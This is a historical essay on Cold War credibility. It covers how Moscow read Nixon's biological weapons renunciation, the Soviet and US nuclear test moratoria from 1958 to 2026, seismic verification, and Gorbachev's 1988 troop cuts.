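Alibek left convinced that the United States had stopped. He was a scientist who knew what a working program looked like, and he was persuaded by a pattern of neglect that would have been expensive and pointless to stage. The military members of the delegation saw the same rooms and were not convinced. At Pine Bluff, one of them stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to check what it was. Alibek himself admitted that there might be secret work at a site they had not asked to see. Inspectors can establish that particular buildings are empty, but that doesn't prove that a country the size of the United States has no hidden laboratory.

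### Secrets planted by American intelligence

Some of the Soviet distrust came from American disinformation. Dmitri Polyakov, an officer in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, secretly worked for the FBI and the CIA. The Americans used him, along with other sources, to pass Moscow false reports that the United States was running a secret biological weapons program despite Nixon's renunciation. In *Polyakov's Run*, the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff (2000) brought the deception to wider attention and asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

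In a second operation, the FBI used an American sergeant named Cassidy as bait for a Soviet naval attaché in 1959, then ran him as a double agent for two decades. The operation chiefly concerned nerve gas, but Garthoff told a conference at Princeton that it may also have spurred the Soviets to make deadlier biological agents, according to a report reproduced in Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*.

Planted secrets were a particularly damaging way to contradict Nixon, because a government gives more weight to what its spies steal than to what its rival chooses to announce. It assumes that the rival wanted to keep the stolen information hidden. In Jervis's terms, a stolen document looks like an index, something too difficult to fake, but the planted secrets were as easy to fake as a public statement. Soviet officials who trusted Polyakov were reasoning sensibly from false evidence, and the more they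 believed him, the more the public renunciation looked like part of the cover story.

It is uncertain how much harm the deception did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose 2012 book is the fullest history of the Soviet program, call it "a horrendous mistake by the United States". They think it may have reinforced an existing belief in Moscow. Their most specific claim is that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the Americans were doing so, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

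The dates do not establish whether the false reports influenced Moscow's decision to expand its biological program. The Soviet leadership had approved the main expansion by the end of 1971, and it stepped up the work in January 1973, at about the time it was receiving false reports. If the deception began in the late 1960s, as the Federation of American Scientists' summary says, some of the false reports could have influenced the decision to expand. Later reports could only have encouraged a program that Moscow had already chosen.

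### Did disbelief cause the Soviet expansion or excuse it?

The Soviet program was in poor shape when Nixon made his announcement. For decades the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with the support of Stalin and Khrushchev, had suppressed genetics in Soviet science, and few Soviet microbiologists understood molecular biology. One veteran of the germ weapons program said it had produced so little by the late 1960s that the military command considered closing it. Moscow had nevertheless ordered new preparations in a secret decree in August 1967, citing the large chemical and biological program that the United States did have at the time.

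According to Zilinskas, two men then persuaded the leadership to start again on a much larger scale. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which the Soviet Union was far behind the West. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a memorandum on the need to apply the new techniques to weapons. By one account, which may be apocryphal, he said that party leaders would not pay for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. Several scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought that he had no personal interest in germ warfare and used it to gain funds and power.

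His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had directed the military's biological work since the 1950s. Smirnov faced opponents in the Ministry of Defense who saw no need for biological weapons when the country's nuclear forces were growing. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision may have helped these opponents, because the Americans had apparently reached the same conclusion. If so, the renunciation did carry information to Moscow, and it gave Smirnov a strong reason to discredit it. Zilinskas infers that Smirnov told his colleagues the Americans had lied and had moved their work to companies and universities. The GRU, which habitually exaggerated American strength, would have supplied supporting evidence.

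In 1971 a secret edict gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, the agency that Alibek later helped run. It looked like a civilian organization but answered to a directorate of the General Staff, the military's central planning body. At its peak the whole Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists made antibiotic-resistant strains of anthrax and tularemia, and altered the plague bacterium so that standard tests would miss it until the disease was far advanced.

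People in Moscow knew different things about the American program. Zilinskas considers it certain that the heads of the KGB and GRU had access to intelligence showing that it was over. They may not have passed this on to the generals and politicians, who had no independent way to dispute an alarming report. The laboratory scientists heard only the briefings. After his American tour, Alibek similarly concluded that the most senior officials must have known the program had ended, and that they pretended otherwise to give their staff a sense of urgency. Both men inferred what these officials knew from the quality of Soviet intelligence, because the archives are closed and nobody from the top of the Soviet program has spoken candidly.

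There is better evidence that the expansion did not depend on disbelief. A country that builds a weapon because it fears attack usually wants its enemy to know about it, since a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. The Soviet Union hid its program completely, and Zilinskas thinks surprise was one of the program's main attractions. The General Staff could hope to spread disease among Americans who had survived a nuclear war and had no defense against the new strains. If anything, that plan would have been more attractive if the United States really had given up biological weapons. Many of the former weapons scientists also named China as the likely target, and nothing Nixon did at Fort Detrick could have changed how the Soviets thought about the Chinese army.

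In 1988, while Gorbachev was seeking better relations with the West, Alibek met with officers to plan how to load anthrax onto SS-18 missiles, which could reach American cities. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviets never completed or tested a system for delivering germs by SS-18, but they did work on the agents. Gorbachev overcame the Ministry of Defense on nuclear and conventional arms but failed to abolish the biological program. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from the University of Maryland's center for security studies, lists the reason for this failure as an unanswered question. Alibek's explanation is that the program began out of fear and later continued because of Kremlin politics, with officials unwilling to give it up.

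Many of the people who did the work probably did disbelieve Nixon, and this disbelief helped the program's sponsors win their case. It may also have enlarged the anthrax effort. But the sponsors had other motives, and a more convincing American renunciation would not have changed most of them. Zilinskas names six factors behind the decision, including the existing program, the scientists' ambitions, the military's desire for any new Western technology and the good prospects for secrecy. Fear of an American program is on his list chiefly as the argument scientists used to get funding. Elsewhere in the same study he treats distrust of Nixon as important, so even the leading specialist does not weigh it consistently.

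### A treaty without inspectors

Judged by the treaty that followed, the renunciation succeeded quickly. Britain had presented a draft treaty against biological weapons in 1969, and NSDM 35 committed the United States to its principles. The Soviet Union at first refused to negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, but it changed its position in 1971 and negotiated a final text with the United States. On April 10, 1972, governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Its parties promised not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes.

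The American and Soviet negotiators dropped two parts of the British draft treaty, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. By signing the treaty, Moscow publicly matched the American step in the same period that it secretly approved the expansion. To anyone who judged reciprocity by signatures, Nixon's example appeared to have worked. The treaty also made the Soviet program more secret, because the program was now illegal. Officials classified it more highly than the nuclear program, and Western governments learned its true scale only from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989.

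The journalist Ed Regis, in a history of the American program, called Nixon's decision naive and one of the grandest failures in recent political history because the Soviet Union went on to cheat. Tucker thinks this is too harsh and that many more states would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had not helped make them illegitimate. His claim is hard to test because nobody can count the programs that governments decided not to start, but he is judging the renunciation by one of Nixon's own aims.

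The United States did not reverse its decision as evidence of Soviet cheating accumulated, partly because American intelligence on the Soviet program was meager and often dubious throughout the 1970s. Ignorance became a weaker explanation after 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, and it no longer applied by 1992, when the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program had existed. Washington still did not resume offensive work, because Soviet cheating had not changed Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons. His advisers had thought them of little military use, nuclear weapons could deter a germ attack, and a cheap means of mass killing would help weaker countries more than the United States.

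## Why did Washington dismiss the Soviet nuclear test moratoria?

The Soviet Union twice stopped testing nuclear weapons during the Cold War and called on the United States to do the same. Weapons designers use test explosions to find out whether new warheads work, so a country that stops while its rival continues can expect to fall behind. American officials nevertheless treated both halts mainly as publicity. They had good grounds for this in 1958. The evidence was more mixed by 1986, but the Reagan administration also wanted to keep testing whether or not the Soviets were sincere.

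### The halt of 1958

In December 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposed that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all stop nuclear testing on January 1 (*Letter, Nikolai Bulganin to Dwight D. Eisenhower*, 1957). The three powers did not agree on a halt, and the Soviet Union tested heavily in early 1958. On March 31 it announced that it would stop alone. Bulganin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Western leaders that people's health could not wait, but that his country would consider itself free to resume if the other nuclear powers kept testing (*End of Nuclear Tests*, a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive).

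The next American test series was already public knowledge and about to begin when the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), Eisenhower called it "peculiar" that a country that had just finished tests of "unprecedented intensity" should promise in "bold headlines" to stop and then add in "small type" that it might start again.

Both of his complaints were sound. Scientists need months after a test series to analyze the results and prepare new devices, so a halt right after one disrupts a weapons program least. And since Moscow knew the American tests were coming, it could expect to be free of its promise within weeks. A Soviet government with no interest in a test ban could easily have made the same announcement, so Washington could learn very little from it about Soviet intentions.

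The announcement had more effect on the public. American newspapers criticized their government for conceding a "devastating propaganda lead", according to *Press Views On A-Test Ban* in Papers Past. In Britain the Daily Sketch called the halt Khrushchev's "Big April First Trick", while other papers wanted to accept it, according to *World Reactions To Soviet A-Bomb Move*, also in Papers Past. The State Department had replied at once that the Soviet action offered no assurance against cheating, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *Cessation of Nuclear Tests?* (1958). But Eisenhower's advisers also looked for a public answer, and his press secretary, James Hagerty, suggested a high-level conference at the United Nations to agree on a test ban, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the drafting of the reply.

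Western officials recognized the maneuver partly because they had considered using it themselves. In October 1954 a British diplomat, speaking for Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden, suggested that the West could propose a test moratorium to Moscow "without risk of acceptance and with propaganda advantage". Washington decided against the idea. The remark appears in a declassified American chronology published by the human rights group ICAAD.

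The Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn of 1958, after the American and British series. By then Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations on a test ban began. After a final rush of tests on both sides, the three powers stopped in early November without signing an agreement. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume, though it would give notice first. Khrushchev answered that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had joined neither the talks nor the halt, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

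In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare for new tests. He announced at the end of August that testing would resume, and the first explosion followed within days. The series included a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded. The United States responded with small underground tests in September but was not ready for a large atmospheric series until the following April.

Khrushchev had an excuse in the French tests, and no treaty bound him, but he had broken his own public assurance. American officials concluded that the side planning to break a moratorium can prepare in secret while the other lets its test sites and laboratories run down. In March 1962 President Kennedy told Americans that he would never again offer an uninspected moratorium. The Reagan administration was still citing the episode twenty-four years after it happened. In a statement on December 19,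 1985, the White House recalled "some 40 explosions over a period of several weeks" and concluded that moratoria could not be counted on to improve security (Reagan Library 1985).

### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

Kennedy made a unilateral pledge of his own fifteen months after that warning. In a speech at American University on June 10, 1963, he said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow. The pledge was consistent with what he had said in 1962, because other countries could check it without inspectors by collecting the radioactive debris that an atmospheric explosion scatters beyond the tester's borders.

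Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Soviet stations stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. On July 2 Khrushchev proposed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground, and on August 5 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Leaving out underground tests removed the main obstacle, because the two sides had not been able to agree on how many inspections of suspicious tremors each would allow.

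In a 1967 article, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" and treated it as a real-world trial of the idea behind Osgood's GRIT, that small unilateral steps can start a series of matching ones. The sequence fits the idea well, but it had other possible causes. Khrushchev had agreed to receive the negotiators before Kennedy spoke. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and Moscow's quarrel with China, which opposed the treaty, was reaching a crisis in the same weeks. The Soviet Union had rejected a similar partial ban that the United States and Britain offered in August 1962. Khrushchev changed his mind during the next ten months, most of which had passed before the speech.

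Kennedy's pledge also required little sacrifice, because the United States had finished a long atmospheric series in November 1962 and could go on testing underground, as both countries did for decades. Judged by sacrifice alone, the pledge was hardly better evidence of sincerity than the Soviet announcement of 1958. Khrushchev reciprocated because he wanted the treaty, and he could sign it without deciding whether he trusted Kennedy.

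### Gorbachev stops for nineteen months

On July 29, 1985, four months after taking power, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until January 1, 1986, or longer if the United States joined. Reagan declined and instead invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure the force of an American test with their own instruments.

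Gorbachev extended the halt in January 1986 and again in May, in a televised address about the Chernobyl disaster. On August 18 he extended it to January 1, 1987, and challenged Reagan to sign a test ban at a summit that year, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. The State Department replied the same day that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies. By Gorbachev's count, the United States exploded 18 devices in the first year of the Soviet halt, three of them unannounced. The United States tested again on February 3, 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26.

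Washington gave three main reasons for refusing: the timing of the halt, the difficulty of verifying it, and America's own need to test.

American officials repeated Eisenhower's argument about timing. They said that the Soviet Union had stepped up its testing before it stopped, and that it had already finished modernizing its weapons. By the usual count, the Soviet Union carried out ten tests in 1985, all before August, and 27 in the whole of 1984, so there was no obvious rush. The argument also grew weaker each time the moratorium was extended. A country that has just finished a series of tests may lose little by pausing for five months, but over nineteen months it will miss tests it would otherwise have carried out.

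Verification was a stronger objection in August 1985 than it was a year later. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered "certain measures of on-site verification". The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Nuclear Moratorium* pointed out that the offer was vague, and that inspections Washington could demand would be worth much more than inspections that needed a Soviet invitation. But it also noted that seismic detection had improved greatly since 1961, and that inspectors might now be able to catch preparations for a sudden return to testing. The article argued that Washington could find out whether Gorbachev meant the offer only by pressing him for specifics. As a compromise, it proposed a five-year trial of inspections, during which each country could hold perhaps five tests a year at a lower maximum yield.

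The White House wanted better verification for two unratified treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Its December statement called that issue "quite separate" from a moratorium. The White House would have objected even to a perfectly verified halt. The statement said that the United States relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack, so it would have to keep testing for the foreseeable future to ensure that they were effective, safe and reliable. The United States also wanted some tests for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a defense against missiles. The Los Angeles Times article questioned how much the planned tests would add, since potent warheads already existed for the new American missiles. Reagan's advisers nevertheless believed the tests were valuable, and none of their reasons for testing depended on what Gorbachev intended.

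### Propaganda that carried a cost

American analysts saw more in the halt than the public statements suggested. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), a US government office that followed foreign media, examined the August extension in a confidential paper now in the Reagan Library's *USSR* folder of Gorbachev's speeches. The analysts concluded that Gorbachev's address "seemed designed primarily" to appeal to West European and American critics of Reagan's refusal. That was the propaganda reading. But they also found signs that the halt was unpopular at home:

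- Gorbachev acknowledged on television that Soviet citizens had written to him in "justified" alarm about the risk. He had given a similar reassurance in March.
- Nikolai Chervov, the General Staff's spokesman on arms control, told Budapest radio in June that the side that keeps testing gains new information while the other "falls significantly behind".
- The political commentator Aleksandr Bovin said on Soviet television that he was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it".
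- The day after the August address, party leaders called in senior media and ideology officials to give them "propaganda work" on the extension. Most of the leaders present dealt with domestic affairs, so the analysts inferred that the campaign was aimed more at Soviet citizens than at foreigners.

All of these remarks were public, and a government that wants its sacrifice to look large has reason to let its generals complain publicly. A secret Soviet document is more convincing evidence. On December 8, 1986, seven senior officials, including the foreign minister, the defense minister and the head of the KGB, sent the party's Central Committee a *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), which the Wilson Center has published in translation. They wrote that the United States had held 23 tests during the moratorium and that further abstention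 might harm Soviet security. They were not writing for a foreign audience, although the defense minister had an obvious interest in making the case for new tests.

The same paper also supports Washington's suspicions. Its signatories valued the halt for its "great importance in political terms" and wanted to keep that political benefit after it ended. They therefore advised holding roughly as many tests in 1987 as before the moratorium. To "exert further pressure on the US", they suggested that the Soviet Union promise to resume only after the first American test of the new year, and to stop again whenever Washington did. They recommended a Thursday broadcast because Western media covered world events most fully at the end of the week.

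These officials planned for publicity and took a real military risk to get it. Their private words don't show whether Gorbachev would have accepted a permanent ban. An insincere Soviet government would have gained from a halt if it valued the publicity more than the missed tests and could rely on Washington to refuse. It could be fairly confident of that, because the White House had refused quickly and firmly. But the missed tests accumulated, while each new extension probably brought less publicity. The later extensions were therefore better evidence of sincerity than the original announcement.

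The historian Vladislav Zubok writes in Boston Review that Gorbachev wanted to reform the Soviet economy and thought he could not do so without ending the arms race, which would have made a ban welcome. In autumn 1986 Gorbachev told colleagues that the country would lose another round because it was "at the limit of our capabilities". But other Soviet officials had drafted disarmament proposals for a different reason. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and his colleagues wrote the plan to abolish all nuclear weapons that Gorbachev announced in January 1986. They put the chance of American acceptance close to zero and expected to gain propaganda points, according to documents and memoirs that the National Security Archive assembled in 2016. Gorbachev thought Reagan might accept, so an American analyst who dismissed the plan as propaganda would have understood its drafters but misjudged him.

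Washington was divided too. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, told Reagan that the abolition plan was "largely propaganda", and the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw it as an attempt to kill SDI. Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to build on the plan. Reagan wrote in his diary that some advisers wanted to call it a publicity stunt, but he had refused because if it was a stunt, the Soviets would reveal that themselves. In April, Gorbachev asked visiting members of Congress why, if his proposals were propaganda, the Americans did not "test his intentions" by accepting them. Reagan was willing to test those intentions by negotiating over missiles, but he never did so by joining the test moratorium, which would have meant giving up nuclear tests his administration wanted.

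### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

While the governments argued, private American scientists set out to show that outsiders could monitor a halt to testing. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations around each country's main test site. Two physicists led the project, Thomas Cochran for the NRDC and Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, for the Soviet side. In July an American team set up its first instruments at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, and two more stations followed. The three stations were roughly 150 to 250 kilometers from the Semipalatinsk test site, which had been closed to Americans.

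An underground explosion pushes outward in all directions at once, while an earthquake comes from two masses of rock slipping past each other. The two therefore usually produce different proportions of the various types of seismic wave, and distant stations can use this difference to identify large explosions. The faint, rapid vibrations from small explosions die out as they travel, so the scientists wanted to be close. The ground in Kazakhstan proved very quiet and carried those vibrations well. In 1987 the stations recorded chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons, a small fraction of the yield of a one-kiloton nuclear test (1,000 tons of TNT).

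The stations covered Semipalatinsk but not the other Soviet test site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. A tester could also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. When the Soviet Union resumed testing, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during the tests. The scientists could show that testing at Semipalatinsk had stopped, or at least that any secret tests there were very small, but their access depended on Soviet permission.

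Gorbachev soon made use of the project, citing the American equipment near Semipalatinsk in his August address as "clear proof" that he accepted international verification. That same month the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests for a year, provided that the Soviet Union also refrained and allowed monitoring on its territory. House leaders dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, to avoid weakening the president's negotiating position. The scientists had answered the objection about verification, but Reagan's advisers still wanted to test, and the administration did not change its policy.

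### A government and its public

The moratorium persuaded many people who did not decide American policy. Gorbachev could cite support from the UN General Assembly, the West German Social Democrats, the British Labour Party and the "Delhi Six", a group of countries that included India, Mexico and Sweden. Two weeks into the dispute, TIME's *Disarming Tiff* reported that Moscow had gained an unexpected public relations advantage and that questions continued about Washington's "brisk refusal".

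Officials and voters were answering different questions. A voter in Bonn or Boston could ask whether it was fair for the United States to keep testing when the Soviets had stopped. She could want the United States to join the moratorium without trusting Gorbachev, since it could always resume testing if he cheated. An official responsible for the arsenal asked what the United States would lose by stopping, and he remembered how slowly it had resumed testing in 1961. Proof that the Soviet test site was inactive helped answer the voter's question but only part of the official's.

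The halt's popularity with the Western public also made it harder to convince Washington. The more support the halt won in the West, the more an insincere Soviet leadership could hope to gain from it, which made it look more like propaganda to those who already saw it that way. Bidgood and Revill advise raising such steps privately with the rival first to avoid this effect. Moscow also pursued the proposal through confidential channels, as the White House acknowledged, but it had announced the halt to the world and timed it for the Hiroshima anniversary.

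### From measuring tests to banning them

The two governments first cooperated on measuring tests, the aim Washington preferred. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion at Semipalatinsk, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. Both sides compared seismic readings with those from a cable that was buried near the bomb and crushed by the spreading shock wave. The purpose was to check compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* that the treaty had stalled in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. It entered into force in December 1990. Reagan's 1985 invitation had led to better measurement of tests but had not reduced their number.

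Public pressure influenced testing policy later, in both countries. From 1989 a mass movement in Kazakhstan protested against testing at Semipalatinsk, and the republic's president closed the site in August 1991. That October Gorbachev declared another unilateral moratorium for one year, and Russia continued it after the Soviet Union collapsed. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That autumn Congress passed a nine-month halt to American testing and strict limits on later tests, over President George H. W. Bush's objections. The halt became permanent in practice, and the last American test took place on September 23, 1992.

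Gorbachev's halts had given American supporters of a ban a cause and, through the NRDC project, an answer on verification. But by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and much of the demand for new warheads had disappeared with it. It is hard to say how much the earlier restraint contributed. Congress had been willing to limit testing in 1986, during the Cold War, which suggests that it contributed something.

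Negotiators in Geneva then worked on a permanent ban, while China kept testing until July 1996 and France broke its moratorium for a last series in 1995 and 1996. The talks ended without the required unanimity, so the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) by a vote on September 10, 1996, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. President Bill Clinton signed it that month, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Opponents gave much the same reasons as Reagan's officials had in 1985. They argued that the treaty would hamper the modernization of American weapons and that adversaries could cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

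### Testing restraint in late 2026

The CTBT is still not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. They include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Russian officials blame the American refusal to accept international limits, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The major powers therefore still rely on voluntary restraint, as they did in the early 1990s. North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017.

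In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programs. His energy secretary soon denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and none had taken place by late September 2026. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia had also threatened to resume testing, and that both Russia and China deny that they are testing.

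The dispute is now about explosions too small or too well muffled to identify from a distance. The US government says that China held a "decoupled" test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, setting off the device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reached the surrounding rock. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of such tests (NNSA, 2026). Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a group that supports the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), told diplomats in October that the seismic data on the 2020 event were inconclusive. He explained in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site at short notice, but only once it is in force.

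Self-interest also helps keep the United States from testing. It has conducted more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, and experts interviewed by Losey (2025) for *Experts* warned that if it resumed testing, other countries would follow and could catch up in nuclear knowledge. America's own needs were the main argument against a halt in 1985, but they are now a reason to maintain one.

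In October 2026 the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities, an idea China had raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik, citing Western media, reported in *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026) that Washington was also willing to discuss visits to test sites. China still refused any talks that might limit the growth of its arsenal.

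## Why were Gorbachev's troop cuts eventually believed?

Gorbachev's test moratorium convinced few people in the White House. His next large unilateral step was to cut the force that Western Europe feared most, the Soviet army in East Germany and its neighbors. Within nine months American analysts accepted that the withdrawals were real. President George H. W. Bush and his advisers took longer to accept that Soviet aims had changed, and by then Gorbachev had also let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

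### The promise of December 7, 1988

In his *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session* (1988), Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, regardless of the outcome of the East-West talks on conventional weapons. By 1991 it would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. A total of 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks would leave these countries, along with assault landing units and the units that carry an attacking army across rivers. The divisions that stayed would lose many of their tanks and become "unambiguously defensive". Soviet forces in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union would lose a total of 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft.

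He also called every nation's freedom of choice a universal principle with no exceptions. At the time, this was weak evidence of his intentions, because Moscow would have to give something up only if an ally chose to leave.

The headline figure of 500,000 troops was the weakest evidence of Soviet intentions. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988) reported that the Soviet Union had about 5.1 million people in uniform and that a shrinking pool of recruits was making a force of that size hard to maintain. The foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, asked whether the cuts would fall on combat troops or on construction brigades. If the Soviet Union still hoped to dominate Europe, it could have sent half a million laborers home without weakening its plans.

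A Soviet Union planning to attack Western Europe could not have given up the tank divisions so easily. NATO feared that massed Soviet armor would break through its lines in West Germany and drive west before American reinforcements arrived. Such an attack would need tanks close to the border, troops to seize ground behind the front, and equipment for crossing rivers under fire. A defender needs some tanks for counterattacks but has much less use for those troops and the river-crossing equipment.

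Gorbachev's cuts fell most heavily on the forces most useful for an invasion. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* calculated that he had promised to remove more than 40% of the Soviet tank divisions in the region but only 10% of the troops, and singled out the assault-crossing units, which looked to NATO particularly suited to attack. A government planning an invasion would have lost much more by keeping this promise than one with no such plan.

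### A cut that analysts had thought absurd

Two weeks before the speech, American intelligence agencies finished a top secret estimate of Soviet plans for conventional forces, in which they judged that Moscow would rather trade reductions with NATO than make them alone. They thought a gesture was possible, such as withdrawing some troops from Hungary, and warned that the Soviets might pass off a reorganization as a reduction. The National Security Archive (2018) published the estimate with other American and Soviet documents on the speech.

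While Gorbachev was speaking, Douglas MacEachin and two other senior CIA analysts were testifying about the Soviet Union to a closed session of the Senate Intelligence Committee. MacEachin expected Gorbachev to reduce the military's share of Soviet resources eventually, but he dismissed talk of very large cuts as unfounded. When the news came in, he told the senators that his analysts had struggled to get people to consider even a unilateral cut of 50,000 or 60,000 troops. If they had predicted 500,000 a week earlier, he said, "we would have been told we were crazy".

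The agencies' surprise was a reason to take the speech seriously. They had predicted in writing that the Soviet Union they knew would not announce such cuts. By Bayes' rule, an act is strong evidence of sincerity if the observer thought an insincere sender was very unlikely to do it. The estimate had also warned that a reorganization might be disguised as a cut, so skeptics could still doubt the speech until they could see which units were leaving.

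After the speech, Gorbachev met Reagan and Bush, then president-elect, on Governors Island in New York harbor. Reagan was friendly and noncommittal, saying he had received a brief report on the speech and "it all sounded good to him". Bush said he needed a little time to review the issues. Outside the government, Andrew Goodpaster, a retired general who had commanded NATO's forces, called the troop cuts the most significant step since the alliance's founding.

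The Heritage Foundation pointed out that after the cuts, the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would still have twice as many tanks as NATO between the Atlantic and the Urals, two and a half times as much artillery, and one and a half times as many combat aircraft. These ratios mattered for NATO's safety but were little help in judging Gorbachev's sincerity, since even a sincere leader who began with such a surplus would still be ahead after his first cut. The foundation also asked more useful questions about the details. It asked whether the divisions would come from East Germany, where the best Soviet troops were, or mostly from Czechoslovakia and Hungary, whether Moscow would destroy the tanks or park them farther back, and whether it would retire modern T-80s or only obsolete models.

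The timing gave skeptics another reason to wait. The Los Angeles Times' *At the Turning Point on Conventional Arms* noted that the announcement would affect Western budget debates almost immediately, while the withdrawals would come later. A dishonest Soviet government could have enjoyed the benefits for a year or more before giving up much.

Some NATO officials worried instead about public support for defense spending. On the day of the speech, the Italian defense minister, Valerio Zanone, complained to the American envoy Paul Nitze that parliaments were "becoming infected with the sense of diminished threat", which made it difficult to maintain that support. Voters already believed the danger was receding, and this would have been just as much of a problem for Zanone if they were right.

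### Bush takes his time

Bush took office in January 1989 and began a months-long review of national security policy. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, had already told the Soviet leadership that Washington would not be ready to discuss strategic arms by the middle of February. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, opposed an early summit. He later wrote that Gorbachev's UN speech had created a heady optimism "with a largely rhetorical flourish", and that a meeting without concrete results would only help a Soviet propaganda campaign.

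An intelligence estimate written after the speech recorded a split among analysts. Some thought Gorbachev's policies were mainly tactical and that Moscow wanted a rest from the competition, and they saw a serious risk that it would become combative again once its economy recovered. Others saw a fundamental change in how the Soviet leadership understood its interests. Both groups could accept that every promised tank would leave East Germany. Counting tanks could not settle their disagreement, because it was about what a richer Soviet Union would do years later.

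Officials also wondered how long Gorbachev would last. Bowen (2021) studied nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and argues in *Getting Your Message Across* that American officials believed such gestures when the Soviet leader visibly risked his own position to make them. Gorbachev took that risk by announcing cuts that military leaders opposed. Ivan Tretyak, a deputy defense minister, had publicly denounced the idea of unilateral cuts in February 1988, and Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, had repeatedly opposed them. Akhromeyev's retirement became public at the time of the speech.

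In Bowen's account, Bush and Scowcroft took the troop cuts as a real attempt at reassurance but did not change their view of Soviet intentions, because they feared that hard-liners would overthrow Gorbachev and reverse his policies. The conflict with his generals therefore made the cuts more credible but also made them look less likely to last. The fear was reasonable, since hard-liners did attempt a coup in August 1991. The National Security Archive traces some of the military's anger to the treatment of officers whom the cuts displaced. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev had recommended preparing for their early retirement and housing before the speech, but the government never fully followed his advice.

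Bush reciprocated before he was persuaded that Gorbachev was sincere. In May 1989 Gorbachev announced unilateral cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, which won him more favorable publicity in Western Europe. Later that month Bush proposed that NATO and the Warsaw Pact cut their conventional arms and that the United States and the Soviet Union reduce their troops in Europe. He wanted to take the lead in the negotiations, according to an introduction to a memorandum by the US National Intelligence Council (1989). Gorbachev's popularity had made it awkward for Bush to offer nothing, whatever he thought of Gorbachev's motives.

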